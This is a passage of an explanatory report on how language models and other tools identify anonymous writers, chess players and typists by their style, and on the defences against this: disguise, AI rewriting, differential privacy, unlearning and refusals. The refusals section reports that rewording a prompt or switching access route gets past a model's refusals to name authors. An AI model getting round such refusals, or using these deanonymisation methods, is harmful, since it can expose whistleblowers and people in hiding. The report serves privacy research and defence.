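Employees could not opt out at first. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme. Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) reports that Meta then let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026). Employees feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents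 and credit card details.

Later in June, Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could access the recordings, including private conversations. Two months later, the programme had not resumed, and Meta had not disclosed whether it had trained any models on the data. The company has indicated that participation will be optional if the programme returns.

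Heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training* reports a Meta spokesperson's assurance that the recordings were not for surveillance or performance reviews. But the same recordings can be used both to imitate people and to identify them. If Meta stores them under employees' names, it could compare each employee's typing rhythm with that of visitors to its websites, where it could also record typing, and look for employees' pseudonymous accounts. Nothing suggests that Meta has done this, but its promise about how it would use the recordings did not stop the leak from exposing them to other people.

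Many employers monitor their staff without any plan to imitate them. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Patty, a chatbot in Burger King employees' headsets that checks whether cashiers say please and thank you. Bussewitz's *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) reports that thousands of employers track their workers' location, productivity or communications. One expert told her that employers can now build "dossiers" and use them to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour.

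These employers know which workers they are monitoring, so they don't need stylometry to identify them. But the records could later help them identify the author of an anonymous complaint. The data may also leave the company. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers found 121 instances in which nine monitoring products sent workers' data to outside companies, including Meta. Bussewitz writes that the data monitoring programs have shared includes names and email addresses. With those, an outside company can identify a worker without analysing her behaviour.

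### Do general-purpose models raise the risk?

Until recently, identifying an unknown writer took a lot of work. Carreyrou needed more than a year, and Narayanan and colleagues had to collect 100,000 blogs for their 2012 experiment. Lermen and colleagues call the protection this gave most people "practical obscurity", and they argue that language models have ended it.

Desai and colleagues give the strongest evidence for this view. Their single prompt requires no programming, and one model works on reviews, fiction and forum comments. Journalists had similar results before the study appeared. According to FlowingData (2026), Megan McArdle of the *Washington Post* gave Claude the opening chapter of an unpublished science fiction novel, and it named her after 1,132 words. It needed even fewer words from a eulogy she had written for her mother.

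The cost is low too. When Desai and colleagues used a nearly identical prompt to ask whether texts were written by AI, running GPT-6.1 Sol on 1,000 documents cost $27. Claude Fable 5.2, which is much better at naming people, was too expensive for them to run on all of the roughly 37,000 documents in the collection. Its price would matter to someone searching an entire forum, but not to someone curious about one post.

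People also can't take back what a model has learned about them. Someone who deletes her old posts may keep them out of future training data, but models that have already learned from them will not change. For now, the companies that run the best models can restrict or retire them. They would lose that control if a downloadable model became equally good at naming people, but the only downloadable model in the study, DeepSeek's, was much worse at this.

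Mills objects that only well-known writers are at risk, and the data largely support this. In tests on Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right in all five runs for 92.7% of the comments by the users most familiar to the model, but for only 0.4% of the 281 comments by unfamiliar users. Stevens (2026), who calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities, describes a counterexample in *Claude knows who you are*. Claude responded that it did not know him, yet it reliably identified him from his writing. People whom Claude fails to recognise are less likely to write about it, so his case doesn't show how common this is. But it suggests that someone can be identifiable without being famous, if enough of their writing is online.

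Being little known may protect an anonymous writer only temporarily, because anyone who has saved the text can try again to identify its author with each new model. It also gives little protection against an employer or former partner who already has samples of the person's writing.

Other identifiers are often easier to use than style. Lermen and colleagues cite research showing that a postcode, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans, and that knowing where someone was at four different times is enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. A company or police force with such data seldom needs to analyse anyone's prose. But a stranger who is angry about a forum post usually has only the post. People in danger may have hidden their location and used a new email address, which leaves their writing as the main clue. Language models therefore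 make the most difference to careful people and to attackers who have no access to official or company records, by raising the risk to the former and the power of the latter.

Recognition also protects people. It can reveal that a thief has taken over an account, that an attacker has submitted code under a trusted developer's name, or that several advertisements come from the same trafficker. It is less reliable against imitation. A model used to check whether a message is genuine could mistake an imitation for the real person's writing, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with some of its own imitations of Reddit users.

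Most of these protective uses compare new behaviour with the record of one known account, and the account's owner can agree to this in advance. Trafficking investigators need to link strangers' texts without consent, but they can use a specialised tool with restricted access. Neither kind of use requires a chatbot that names the author of any text for anyone who asks.

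## Can people hide their style?

Adversarial stylometry is the practice of changing how one writes to mislead programs that recognise authors. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) introduced the term and quoted Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former WikiLeaks spokesman who had seen the need for it. He wrote in 2011 that an author-recognition program would have exposed the same two people behind all of the organisation's press releases, document summaries and correspondence, even though WikiLeaks officially had many more volunteers.

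An earlier result had suggested that tiny changes might be enough to hide an author's style. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey, describes a 2006 experiment by Kacmarcik and Gamon on the *Federalist* papers, in which altering 14 words per thousand changed the author that a standard method named. But Kacmarcik and Gamon altered the numbers they gave the program, not the essays, so they didn't have to produce readable sentences.

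### People disguising their own writing

Brennan and his co-authors tested whether ordinary people could disguise their writing style. They recruited 45 writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each writer submitted at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing and wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how. In the other, they described their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of *The Road*. The job took about an hour and paid up to five dollars.

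Three programs learned from the existing writing and then tried to identify who had written the new passages. The strongest used 557 features, most of them the frequencies of function words, and picked the author of an ordinary passage out of 45 people about 83% of the time. On the disguised passages, it did only somewhat better than guessing, and the other two did no better than guessing. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. The strongest program was about half as likely as the others to make this mistake.

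These results exaggerate the effect of disguise because the experiment had no control group. The 83% came from passages of each person's existing writing, which often shared a topic with that person's other samples. The new passages were about neighbourhoods and daily routines, so they would have been harder to attribute even without a disguise. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) added a randomly chosen control group, who described their neighbourhoods in their normal style. With ten candidates, the programs identified about 40% of these writers, compared with about 20% of those who hid their style or imitated McCarthy. Guessing would identify 10%. So disguise helps, but much of the fall in the original experiment probably came from the change of topic.

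The writers lost little by hiding their style. Most used shorter sentences and simpler words, which made the passages easier to read. This simpler style suits a description of a neighbourhood better than a complaint about an accounting method.

Machine translation into another language and back was less successful in 2012. A single round trip typically lowered accuracy from 65% to 50%, and one sentence from *The Road* came back from German with the phrase "dead set on always there". In the replication, which used newer software, a round trip through Japanese protected writers about as well as imitating McCarthy did. The meaning mostly survived, although one writer's "instalator" became "information". Some spelling mistakes also survived. Another writer's "optomistic" came through German unchanged, and a habitual misspelling is a clue that a disguise should remove.

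### Rewriting by AI

A language model can now rewrite a whole text in seconds. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon write two new versions of each text from their study, with instructions to make the author's style harder to identify without changing the content or meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
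| Contributed reviews | Both | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |
| Public reviews | Both | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting reduced correct answers by almost two-thirds for the contributed reviews but by only about a tenth for papers. Rewriting doesn't change a paper's methods and results or a story's plot. Identifying the reviewers may have depended more on wording, but only six people wrote the reviews, so the large drop may not be typical.

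Rewriting protected well-known authors least. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of the 34 stories by people it rated very familiar, and after rewriting it still identified 27.5 on average. The test did not include the stronger Claude Fable 5.2, so rewriting may protect less against the best current model than these figures suggest.

Rewriting might hide an author's style better if it targeted the features that identify the author. Zhang and Zhang had their attribution system generate an explanation of why it matched an article to a journalist, then turned that explanation into instructions for rewriting. For example, if the match was based on long sentences and a favourite technical term, the instructions would be to shorten the sentences and replace the term.

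| Version of the article | Is it by this journalist? (F1) | True author in the first three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall. Half of the test articles were by the suspected journalist, so tossing a coin would score about 0.5. A plain paraphrase made the system fail far more often when it had to search for the author, but hardly affected it when it already had a suspect. With many candidates, even a small loss of evidence can move the right person off the shortlist. Paraphrasing may therefore protect someone from a stranger who has no suspect in mind, but not from an employer who already suspects her.

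Guided rewriting looks much better against both, but the test favoured it, because the system that tried to identify the authors was the one whose explanations had guided the rewriting. Another attacker might rely on clues that those explanations left out. Zhang and Zhang also compared embeddings of the articles before and after rewriting and concluded that the meaning was largely unchanged. That check can miss small but serious errors, such as a wrong number or a missing "not".

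### What rewriting leaves behind

Suppose an engineer at a harbour authority posts this anonymously:

*Honestly, I've looked after these tide gauges since 2009 and the Harwick one reads 4 cm high every time they dredge, whatever head office reckons.*

An AI might turn it into:

*Having maintained the tide gauges since 2009, I have observed that the Harwick gauge overstates the water level by 4 cm after dredging, contrary to management's position.*

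The rewriting has removed "honestly", "reckons", the contraction and the chatty rhythm. It has kept the subject, the argument with head office and a fact that perhaps three people know, one of whom started in 2009. Anyone at the authority could name the engineer from either version. To protect him, the AI would have to write something like *Some measuring equipment gives inaccurate readings after maintenance work*, which almost anyone could have written but nobody could use to find the faulty gauge.

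Wen and Li's artificial interviews show how well an attacker can identify speakers without their style. GPT-5.4-mini wrote them all, so none contained the speaker's own prose. To test protections, the researchers took 143 interviews whose speakers at least one model had identified, altered them in several ways, and ran 12 model setups on each version. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy of Kimi K3, one of the strongest models.

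| Change to the interviews | Characters changed | Average | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask them, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Delete passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking names is the standard way to anonymise text for publication, but it does little here because a job, a project and a period of time can together identify someone. After masking, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews.

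False details worked best on average and defeated all 12 setups in 44 of the 143 interviews. But they make the interview untrue, which would ruin it as research data or a complaint. They may also lead an attacker to somebody else. When the right person's name was in the models' search results but they still chose wrongly, they named another specific person 81.6% of the time.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured this loss of usefulness. They used 53 of Anthropic's real interviews in which an AI agent had found strong evidence of who was speaking. For each interview, they paired facts about the speaker with facts about what the speaker had reported, such as a person's profession with a particular complaint about AI. They measured usefulness as the share of the 4,758 pairs that a reader could still recover from the altered interviews.

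The paper's own method, AURA, first uses a model with web search to list the kinds of detail that could identify the speaker. A model then rewrites the interview repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. AURA compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed, generates several replacements for only those passages, and picks the version that reveals least. If two versions reveal equally little, it picks the more useful one.

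| Method | Speakers GPT-5.4-mini identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mask names and similar items | 40 | 95.6% |
| One detailed rewriting prompt | 33 | 96.5% |
| One short rewriting prompt | 18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier AI anonymiser | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, best version for usefulness | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, weak | 10 | 59.3% |
| Random word replacement, strong | 0 | 0.0% |

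The detailed prompt, which told the model what to preserve as well as what to change, protected fewer people than the short one. Strong random replacement hid everyone but made the text not worth reading. This method is a form of differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much each original word can influence the output. AURA offers no such guarantee, but it was the better compromise because it exposed fewer speakers than the earlier anonymiser and kept more of the content intact. With only 53 interviews, a difference of five people is modest.

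AURA also works with models that people can run on their own computers, so a whistleblower doesn't have to give an undisguised draft to the company behind an online service. According to the replication of the 2012 experiment, doing so is an unacceptable risk for someone hiding from a government or a large firm that monitors internet traffic.

### Chess moves, code, keystrokes and gestures

A chess player can most easily disguise herself by changing her openings. The embedding program of McIlroy-Young and colleagues places one player's e4 and d4 games as far apart as games by two different people. If all of Anna's known games as White begin with e4, and she always plays d4 on an anonymous account, that account's games would, on average, look no more like her known games than a stranger's would.

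The researchers did not measure how often their program would still find the right player after such a switch. Anna also has to change more than one move, because she plays Black in half her games and needs new replies there too. Her known games must contain few examples of the new openings, or an attacker can compare her new games with old ones that began the same way. This does no harm to a professional who wants to practise new openings, but an amateur will lose more games in unfamiliar positions. If those positions made her play 50 rating points worse, her expected score against equal opponents would fall from 50% to about 43%.

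Programmers can run a formatting tool and rename their variables, but this leaves the code's structure unchanged, which can be enough to identify them. To hide the structure too, they could replace one kind of loop with another, split functions or store a result before returning it. Software could automate such changes and keep the ones that lower a recognition program's confidence. The code would still run, but colleagues would find it harder to read and maintain, and an open-source project might reject it.

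Publishing only the compiled program does not reliably hide a programmer's style, because some of it survives even in optimised programs. Withholding the source code also prevents other people from checking or improving it.

Random delays disguise typing only briefly, because they average out over many keystrokes. Suppose software delays every key press and every release by a random time between 0 and 100 milliseconds. Each hold time, the time a key stays down, then has an added error with a standard deviation of about 41 milliseconds. The average delay is the same for presses and releases, so the average hold time does not shift. The error in that average is only about 6 milliseconds over 50 keystrokes and 1.3 milliseconds over 1,000. A typist who holds keys 10 milliseconds longer than her colleague would soon be recognisable again.

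Sending the letters at fixed intervals would remove the rhythm more thoroughly, but they would appear late, especially for a fast typist. Writing the text elsewhere and pasting it in avoids the delay and gives the website no keystrokes to time. But then the website can't use typing rhythm to protect the account against thieves.

Random noise fails in virtual reality for the same reason. If a headset reports its height 60 times a second with a random error of 5 cm each time, averaging 100 seconds of data reduces the error to less than a millimetre. Adding the same false amount throughout a session hides a person's height much better, especially if the software picks a new amount for each session. It would not hide the way the person swings their arms. Altering the hand positions too would hide more, but a player's sword might then miss blocks the player had aimed at correctly, and two people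 in a virtual meeting might be unable to shake hands.

### An attacker who expects the disguise

The programs in the 2012 experiment and its replication learned only from undisguised writing, and Zhang and Zhang likewise compared rewritten articles with ordinary ones. A shared task that ran from 2016 to 2018 tested disguising methods against recognition programs built for earlier competitions. None of these tests shows how well a disguise works against an attacker who has studied it.

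The word "upon" in the *Federalist* papers shows why that matters. In a 2,000-word essay, Hamilton would be expected to use it six times on average, and Madison once in every three such essays. Suppose someone runs an essay through a tool that changes nine in ten uses of "upon" to "on", and a single "upon" remains. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, an attacker who doesn't know about the tool will calculate odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of Madison. An attacker who applies the tool to both men's known essays will learn to expect 0.6 uses from Hamilton and 0.03 from Madison, and will calculate odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of Hamilton.

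The disguise still destroys some evidence. More than half of Hamilton's rewritten essays would contain no "upon", and an attacker who had studied the tool could conclude very little from that. An attacker who had not studied it would be almost certain that the wrong man wrote them, which makes the disguise look far more effective than it is.

An attacker could prepare for an AI rewriter in the same way, by running every candidate's known writing through the model the writer used and comparing the results with the anonymous text. He would first have to find out which model that was, but the best models can already identify which of the largest companies' AI produced a text, and earlier researchers could guess which languages a translated text had passed through.

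When people disguise their writing by hand, the attacker rarely has other disguised samples by the same person, but he can still learn from other people's attempts. Most of the writers in the 2012 experiment changed the length of their words and sentences, so an attacker could give those features less weight and concentrate on the ones people forget to change. The only program that stayed above chance in that experiment also used by far the most features.

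People cannot disguise text that others have already saved. If Anna has posted under a pseudonym for five years and starts using an AI rewriter today, her old posts still carry her style and the pseudonym connects them to the new ones, so she would also need a new account. Her old signed writing also remains available for comparison, and models that learned from it retain what they learned. A disguise also has to withstand every later model that someone tries on the same text. Li and colleagues warn that stronger attackers may reveal risks that their tests did not, and advise publishers of interviews to tell participants that some risk remains.

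### Can hiding be a signature?

A disguise may be noticeable even when it hides the author. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports that one program recognised five of six deceptive documents from Brennan and Greenstadt's first, smaller collection. It also wrongly classed six of 28 honest documents as deceptive.

Six disguised texts are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and even if the figures were accurate, the program would be of little use for searching a forum. If 100 out of 10,000 posts were disguised, it would flag about 83 of them along with more than 2,100 undisguised ones. In a small group, a manager may notice a disguise without a program. If nine employees answer a staff survey in their usual way and the tenth suddenly writes in short, plain sentences, the change draws attention to her.

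AI rewriting leaves its own marks, which the best models usually recognise. Whether this is dangerous depends on how many other people use AI to write. So many of the reviews that Desai and colleagues collected from journals were AI-written that another would hardly stand out. They also cite an estimate that AI produced 31% of the better-quality text on the web in August 2026. But in a support group where everyone else writes without AI, the same smooth prose could make readers suspicious or lead a moderator to delete the post.

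An unusual disguise is riskier than a common one. If someone imitates the same novelist in every anonymous post, that recognisable style can link the posts even if they appear under different names.

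## Can developers build models that imitate without identifying?

People can disguise their style only in what they have yet to write or play. Developers could also protect people who take no precautions, because they decide what a model learns from, what it retains and who may use it. However, few protections work against both of the main kinds of attacker. One kind gives a language model an unsigned text and asks who wrote it, which works only if the model learned about the writer in training. The other already has signed samples and compares them with the unsigned behaviour, perhaps without using the developer's model at all.

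### Names, labels and quotas

Suppose a chess site shares its games with researchers and replaces "Anna" with "player 40817". All her games still carry the same number. Anyone who has a hundred games under her real name can compute her style from them and look for the numbered player whose style is most similar. The 2021 embedding program found the right player this way in 86% of cases, even without the opening moves.

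The site would protect her better by dropping the number too and releasing each game separately. An attacker would then have to recognise her from single games, where the typical error is about ten times as large as in an average over 100 games. This would not harm a population model such as Maia, which needs players' ratings but not their accounts, but nobody could train personalised models on such data. Separating the games would also not protect players whose games are already public under usernames, as on Lichess, because anyone could look up the same sequence of moves.

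Language models can learn to connect a style with a name when a web page shows both. A developer could remove usernames from forum pages before training. A chatbot would be almost as useful if it couldn't match Reddit comments to accounts, but people expect it to name the author of a famous novel. Removing usernames would also miss names in the text itself, as when a reply addresses the writer by name. There seems to be no published test of how much removing usernames would reduce a model's ability to name people.

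Developers can also limit how much each person contributes to the training data. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on emails from the energy company Enron. Half of the senders had written no more than two of the emails, but one had written 5,049. Perplexity describes a model's uncertainty about the next token, and a perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The model's perplexity rose from 19.5 with at most ten emails per sender to 23.0 with at most two.

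A quota on each person's data stops prolific people from dominating a model, but it doesn't hide anyone's style. Tang and colleagues needed only about 20 games to personalise a chess model.

### A guarantee for each person

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much a model can depend on one person's data. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains everything a certain person contributed and the other contains none of it. The procedure satisfies user-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

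Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If δ is zero, adding or removing Anna's whole record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A positive δ allows for rare failures. *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Vinod and colleagues, 2024) gives n^(−1.1) as a reasonable value of δ for n people, which is about 0.00004 for 10,000.

The next table ignores δ. Its middle rows show how sure an attacker could become, by inspecting the model, that Anna's data was used. The last row comes from the Enron experiment, where perplexity without privacy protection was 18.6.

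| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any probability | 2.7 times | 2,981 times |
| Attacker's belief, if it was 50% before | At most 73% | At most 99.97% |
| Attacker's belief, if it was 1% before | At most 2.7% | At most 97% |
| Perplexity on Enron emails | 33.4 | 28.3 |

With ε = 8, the guarantee alone would allow an attacker to be nearly certain, and the model is still much worse at predicting emails. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless cite guidance that values up to 10 are reasonable in most machine-learning applications. The guarantee describes the worst case, and real attackers usually learn far less.

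To achieve the guarantee, Chua and colleagues chose a random batch of people at each training step. They used a few emails by each person to calculate how that person's writing would change the model. They shrank any change above a fixed limit, averaged the changes over the batch and added random noise in proportion to the limit. Habits that many people share add up over the batches, while one person's habits mostly disappear in the noise.

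A guarantee that covers single documents gives weaker protection to a person who wrote many of them. A guarantee of ε for each email weakens to kε for someone who wrote k emails. If ε is 1 for each email, it is 5,049 for Enron's most prolific sender, which is no protection. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, recommends protecting whole users or larger groups whenever possible. According to Chua and colleagues, most earlier evaluations of private training for language models had protected only single texts.

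Differentially private training needs less computation than it used to, but it can still reduce a model's quality considerably. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) reports that well-chosen training settings need 5 to 100 times less computation than baseline settings for similar privacy and quality. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) found only a limited loss of performance in agents that learn by trial and error. But *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes the loss of quality in privately fine-tuned language models as often substantial.

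User-level privacy could protect against naming more than the table suggests. The guarantee still holds for anything later computed from a private model's output, a property that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls post-processing invariance. It therefore also covers the model's answer to "who wrote this?" Suppose a model trained without Anna's writing would name her as the author of a text once in a million attempts. If δ is negligible, training on her writing could raise this to at most 2.7 in a million with ε = 1, and to 0.3% with ε = 8. So an ε of 8 would make Anna very hard to identify among many possible authors, even though it does almost nothing to hide whether she took part.

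This holds only if the protected record includes everything that connects Anna's style to her name. If each email is included only in its sender's record, Anna's record leaves out Ben's replies that quote her. The model would also learn very few facts that only one person had written about, and a chatbot needs many such facts.

### Learning from groups

Developers can model types of people instead of individuals, as Maia already does by grouping chess players by skill. In Omi and colleagues' chess experiments, ignoring individual style entirely lowered the share of correctly predicted moves from 59.0% to 54.4%. The accuracy of models trained on groups of similar players should fall somewhere in between.

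Tang and colleagues' full method improved on a model based only on a new player's rating. About half of that improvement came from starting with a mixture of similar players, before any fitting to the player's own moves. However, they calculated a separate mixture for each player, and a detailed enough mixture itself identifies the player. Assigning each player to one of a few groups reveals less. With 40 groups of equal size, knowing someone's group narrows 40,000 candidates to 1,000.

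The groups also have to be large. Omi and colleagues merged the games of two players, trained one style vector on them, and found that it closely resembled the average of the players' separate vectors. If Ben knows the average and his own vector, he can estimate Anna's by doubling the average and subtracting his own. In a group of 50, he would need the other 48 vectors as well, or the group's average from before and after Anna joined.

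Sharma and colleagues turned the idea of a shared style into a formal guarantee for models that learn from many people's decisions, such as doctors' choices of treatment. For each sequence of actions, their method adds up each person's probability of producing it. If 2,000 chess players each have a 30% chance of playing a certain opening, the total is 600, and removing Anna changes it by less than one. If Anna plays an unusual line 90% of the time and everyone else plays it once in 10,000 games, the total is about 1.1 and depends mostly on her. The method adds noise to the total and compares the result with a threshold. It trains on sequences above the threshold without further noise, and on the rest with the noisy procedure described earlier.

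This approach did better than noisy training alone in the researchers' tests on standard simulated tasks. They acknowledge that it has an unavoidable drawback. If one doctor gets much better results by doing something nobody else does, a model that protects her identity cannot fully learn her technique.

### Removing a person afterwards

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. The surest method is to retrain the model without that data, but retraining a large language model for each request takes too much computation. Other methods use less computation by adjusting the existing parameters. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) lists unlearning among the main privacy techniques, alongside differential privacy.

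In a chess model with style vectors, a developer can easily remove part of what the model learned about Anna by deleting her 256 numbers. But her games also helped train the adapters that all players share, and those would remain. A language model doesn't store what it has learned about a writer in a separate place. To test unlearning, a developer could ask the model who wrote a writer's unsigned texts before and after the procedure, using several prompts and levels of reasoning effort. The level of effort matters because more of it helped Claude Fable 5.2 identify people it was only slightly familiar with. It is unclear whether any current unlearning method would pass this test.

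### Was my data used?

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on particular data. It can expose people, for example if the model was trained on posts from a support group. It can also help someone who suspects that a company used her work without permission.

Most methods test whether a specific text was in the training data. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) found that even when a fine-tuned model's first guess for the next token was wrong, it tended to give the actual token a higher probability if it had trained on the text. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their test found 14.0% of the training texts, compared with 1.8% for earlier work. User-level differential privacy with ε = 1 would limit any such test to finding about 0.27% at the same false-positive rate.

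Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026), in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, studied a case closer to behavioural stylometry. They wanted to know whether a model had trained on anything by a certain person, using only other texts by that person. This can work because a model that learned her habits from some comments should predict her other comments better too. They fine-tuned a small language model and scored each new text x of n tokens by

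S(x) = [ln p(x | updated model) − ln p(x | original model)] / n.

They then checked how unusual each score would be for someone known not to have taken part, limited the influence of any single text, and averaged the results for each person. Finally, they compared each person's average with those of a second group of non-participants.

| People tested | AUC | Participants found at a 5% false-positive target | At a 20% target |
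|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 0.65 | 8.8% | 32.6% |
| Enron staff | 0.83 | 11.3% | 70.1% |
| Developers of the Chromium browser | 0.63 | 8.9% | 36.5% |

These signals are weak. If there were an even chance that a Reddit user's comments had been used in training, a positive result at the 5% level would raise that chance only to 64%. The model was small, though, and each Reddit participant had contributed just 16 comments. A positive result also means little unless the comparison group resembles the person being tested. Accounts created after training, for example, cannot have been in the training data, but their owners may write about newer subjects.

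Companies cannot prevent such tests by hiding the model's probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a test for whole datasets that needs only the model's written responses. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a model on part of the suspected data and measures how much its output changes. The change is larger if the model was already trained on that data.

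### Hiding the personal part

A developer who does build personalised models can keep their inner workings secret. If a chess site published its style vectors, anyone could fit a vector to some anonymous games and look for the nearest match. Withholding the vectors prevents this. But if the site lets people play against the models under the players' names, they could still identify players, because the first method for doing so needed only each model's preferred move.

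Query limits would make that slower. Checking a hundred games, or about 3,000 moves, against 400 personalised models requires 1.2 million queries, which would take four months at a limit of 10,000 a day. But someone with a single suspect would need only 3,000 queries to that suspect's model, and could compare its correct predictions with those of a public population model the same day.

Developers can also make a model's personalised behaviour depend on a key. In *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025) point out that anyone who can run a household robot's personalised model can watch it and infer its owner's habits. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it protects the training data and not what the robot does. In their system, a key such as a password changes the calculations inside the network, so that the robot acts as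 its owner prefers when given the right key and otherwise returns to its general behaviour. The method imitates encryption but lacks its mathematical security. They found that running a network under full encryption could be up to ten million times slower.

The personal part can also stay on the user's device. This is practical for chess, where the shared model and adapters have about 21 million parameters, or roughly 80 megabytes. Larger models may need help from a server. *PrivTune* (2025) splits the fine-tuning of a language model between the user's device and a server, and adds noise to hide the user's data. More noise made attacks less successful but made the model less useful.

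Keeping the vector on the device protects little if the company still receives the behaviour itself. A chess site needs the moves to run the game, so it could fit its own vector. The method protects private drafts or typing rhythm better, because they don't have to leave the device.

### Refusing to name people

Chatbot companies can train their models to refuse to say who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that refusals were rare when they used the companies' programming interfaces (APIs). Even the two Claude models, which refused most often, did so for under 2% of documents. But when the researchers sent the Reddit comments to Claude Fable 5.2 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it gave no answer on 323 of 1,258, compared with 14 through the API.

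They examined this difference with a sample of 500 Reddit comments that over-represented writers familiar to the model. One prompt asked only which user had written the comment. The other, the detailed prompt from their main experiments, asked for observations and reasoning.

| Prompt | Access | Refused | Named someone | Named the right user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Claude Code | 443 | 34 | 22 |
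| Simple | API | 77 | 296 | 157 |
| Detailed | Claude Code | 199 | 291 | 145 |
| Detailed | API | 16 | 480 | 181 |

The researchers had replaced Claude Code's standard instructions with their own and disabled its tools, so neither explains the difference. Whatever the cause, the first row shows that the same model can refuse most of these requests, and the other rows show how easily an attacker can avoid those refusals by changing the wording or the route.

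The stated reasons are also a poor basis for relying on refusals, because the main one weakens as models become more accurate. Of the 443 refusals in the first row, 422 mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person, six mentioned privacy and 19 mentioned a policy.

Stricter refusals would inconvenience people with harmless questions, such as a reader who wants to know who wrote a poem. The model cannot check whether a text is an old poem or a colleague's complaint if the text was not in its training data. It would also have to refuse even when it could not identify the writer, since otherwise a refusal would confirm that the writer is identifiable. Refusals protect nobody once a model can be downloaded, because users can train it not to refuse.

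Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing them, and suggest more frequent refusals as one remedy. They used most of the models through paid interfaces whose terms exclude users' submissions from training. This keeps a submitted text from becoming reference material for later models, but it doesn't help the person the current model names.

### The attacker who brings his own samples

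None of the protections in training stops someone who has signed samples from building their own recogniser and identifying people with it. The 2021 embedding program recognised chess players just as well when their games were left out of its training data, so neither opting out nor perfect unlearning would have protected them.

A model trained with differential privacy can help this attacker. The method is designed to preserve what is true of people in general, and a good population model is the starting point for recognising individuals. The attacker can download the model, fit one style vector to Anna's signed games and another to the anonymous ones, and compare the two. This doesn't violate the privacy guarantee, which covers only the data used in the original training.

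| Protection | Stops a language model naming people from memory? | Stops a recogniser built from signed samples? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing usernames before training | Perhaps partly | No |
| User-level differential privacy | Largely, if the record is complete | No |
| Unlearning | Unclear | No |
| Refusals | Only for attackers who give up easily | No |
| Keeping behaviour on the device | Yes, for that behaviour | Yes, for that behaviour |
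| Not publishing behaviour under names | Yes, for that behaviour | Yes, unless the attacker has his own copy |

The remaining options limit how much behaviour an attacker can collect, with or without names attached. A website can choose not to record keystroke timing. A virtual-reality platform can give other companies' apps less precise movement data than it uses itself, and a chess site can let players hide their old games. These measures also have drawbacks. Hiding games would leave less data for models such as Maia, which exists because Lichess publishes its games. It also wouldn't withdraw the copies that other people have already made.

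Personalisation conflicts with user-level privacy by definition, because a personal model is meant to depend heavily on one person's data. Suppose Anna plays a risky move 40% of the time in a certain position, and a model trained without her games would play it 5% of the time. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a model trained on her games could play it at most 14% of the time, so hiding her this well would make the model a poor imitation of her.

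A developer can avoid part of this conflict by training the shared model with user-level privacy and leaving each user to fit a personal part on her own device. The shared model would reveal little about anyone, and the personal part could imitate its owner as closely as she likes. But she would have to make her own backups, and the company could not use style vectors to detect stolen accounts or banned cheats returning under new names.

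## Does the law protect behavioural style?

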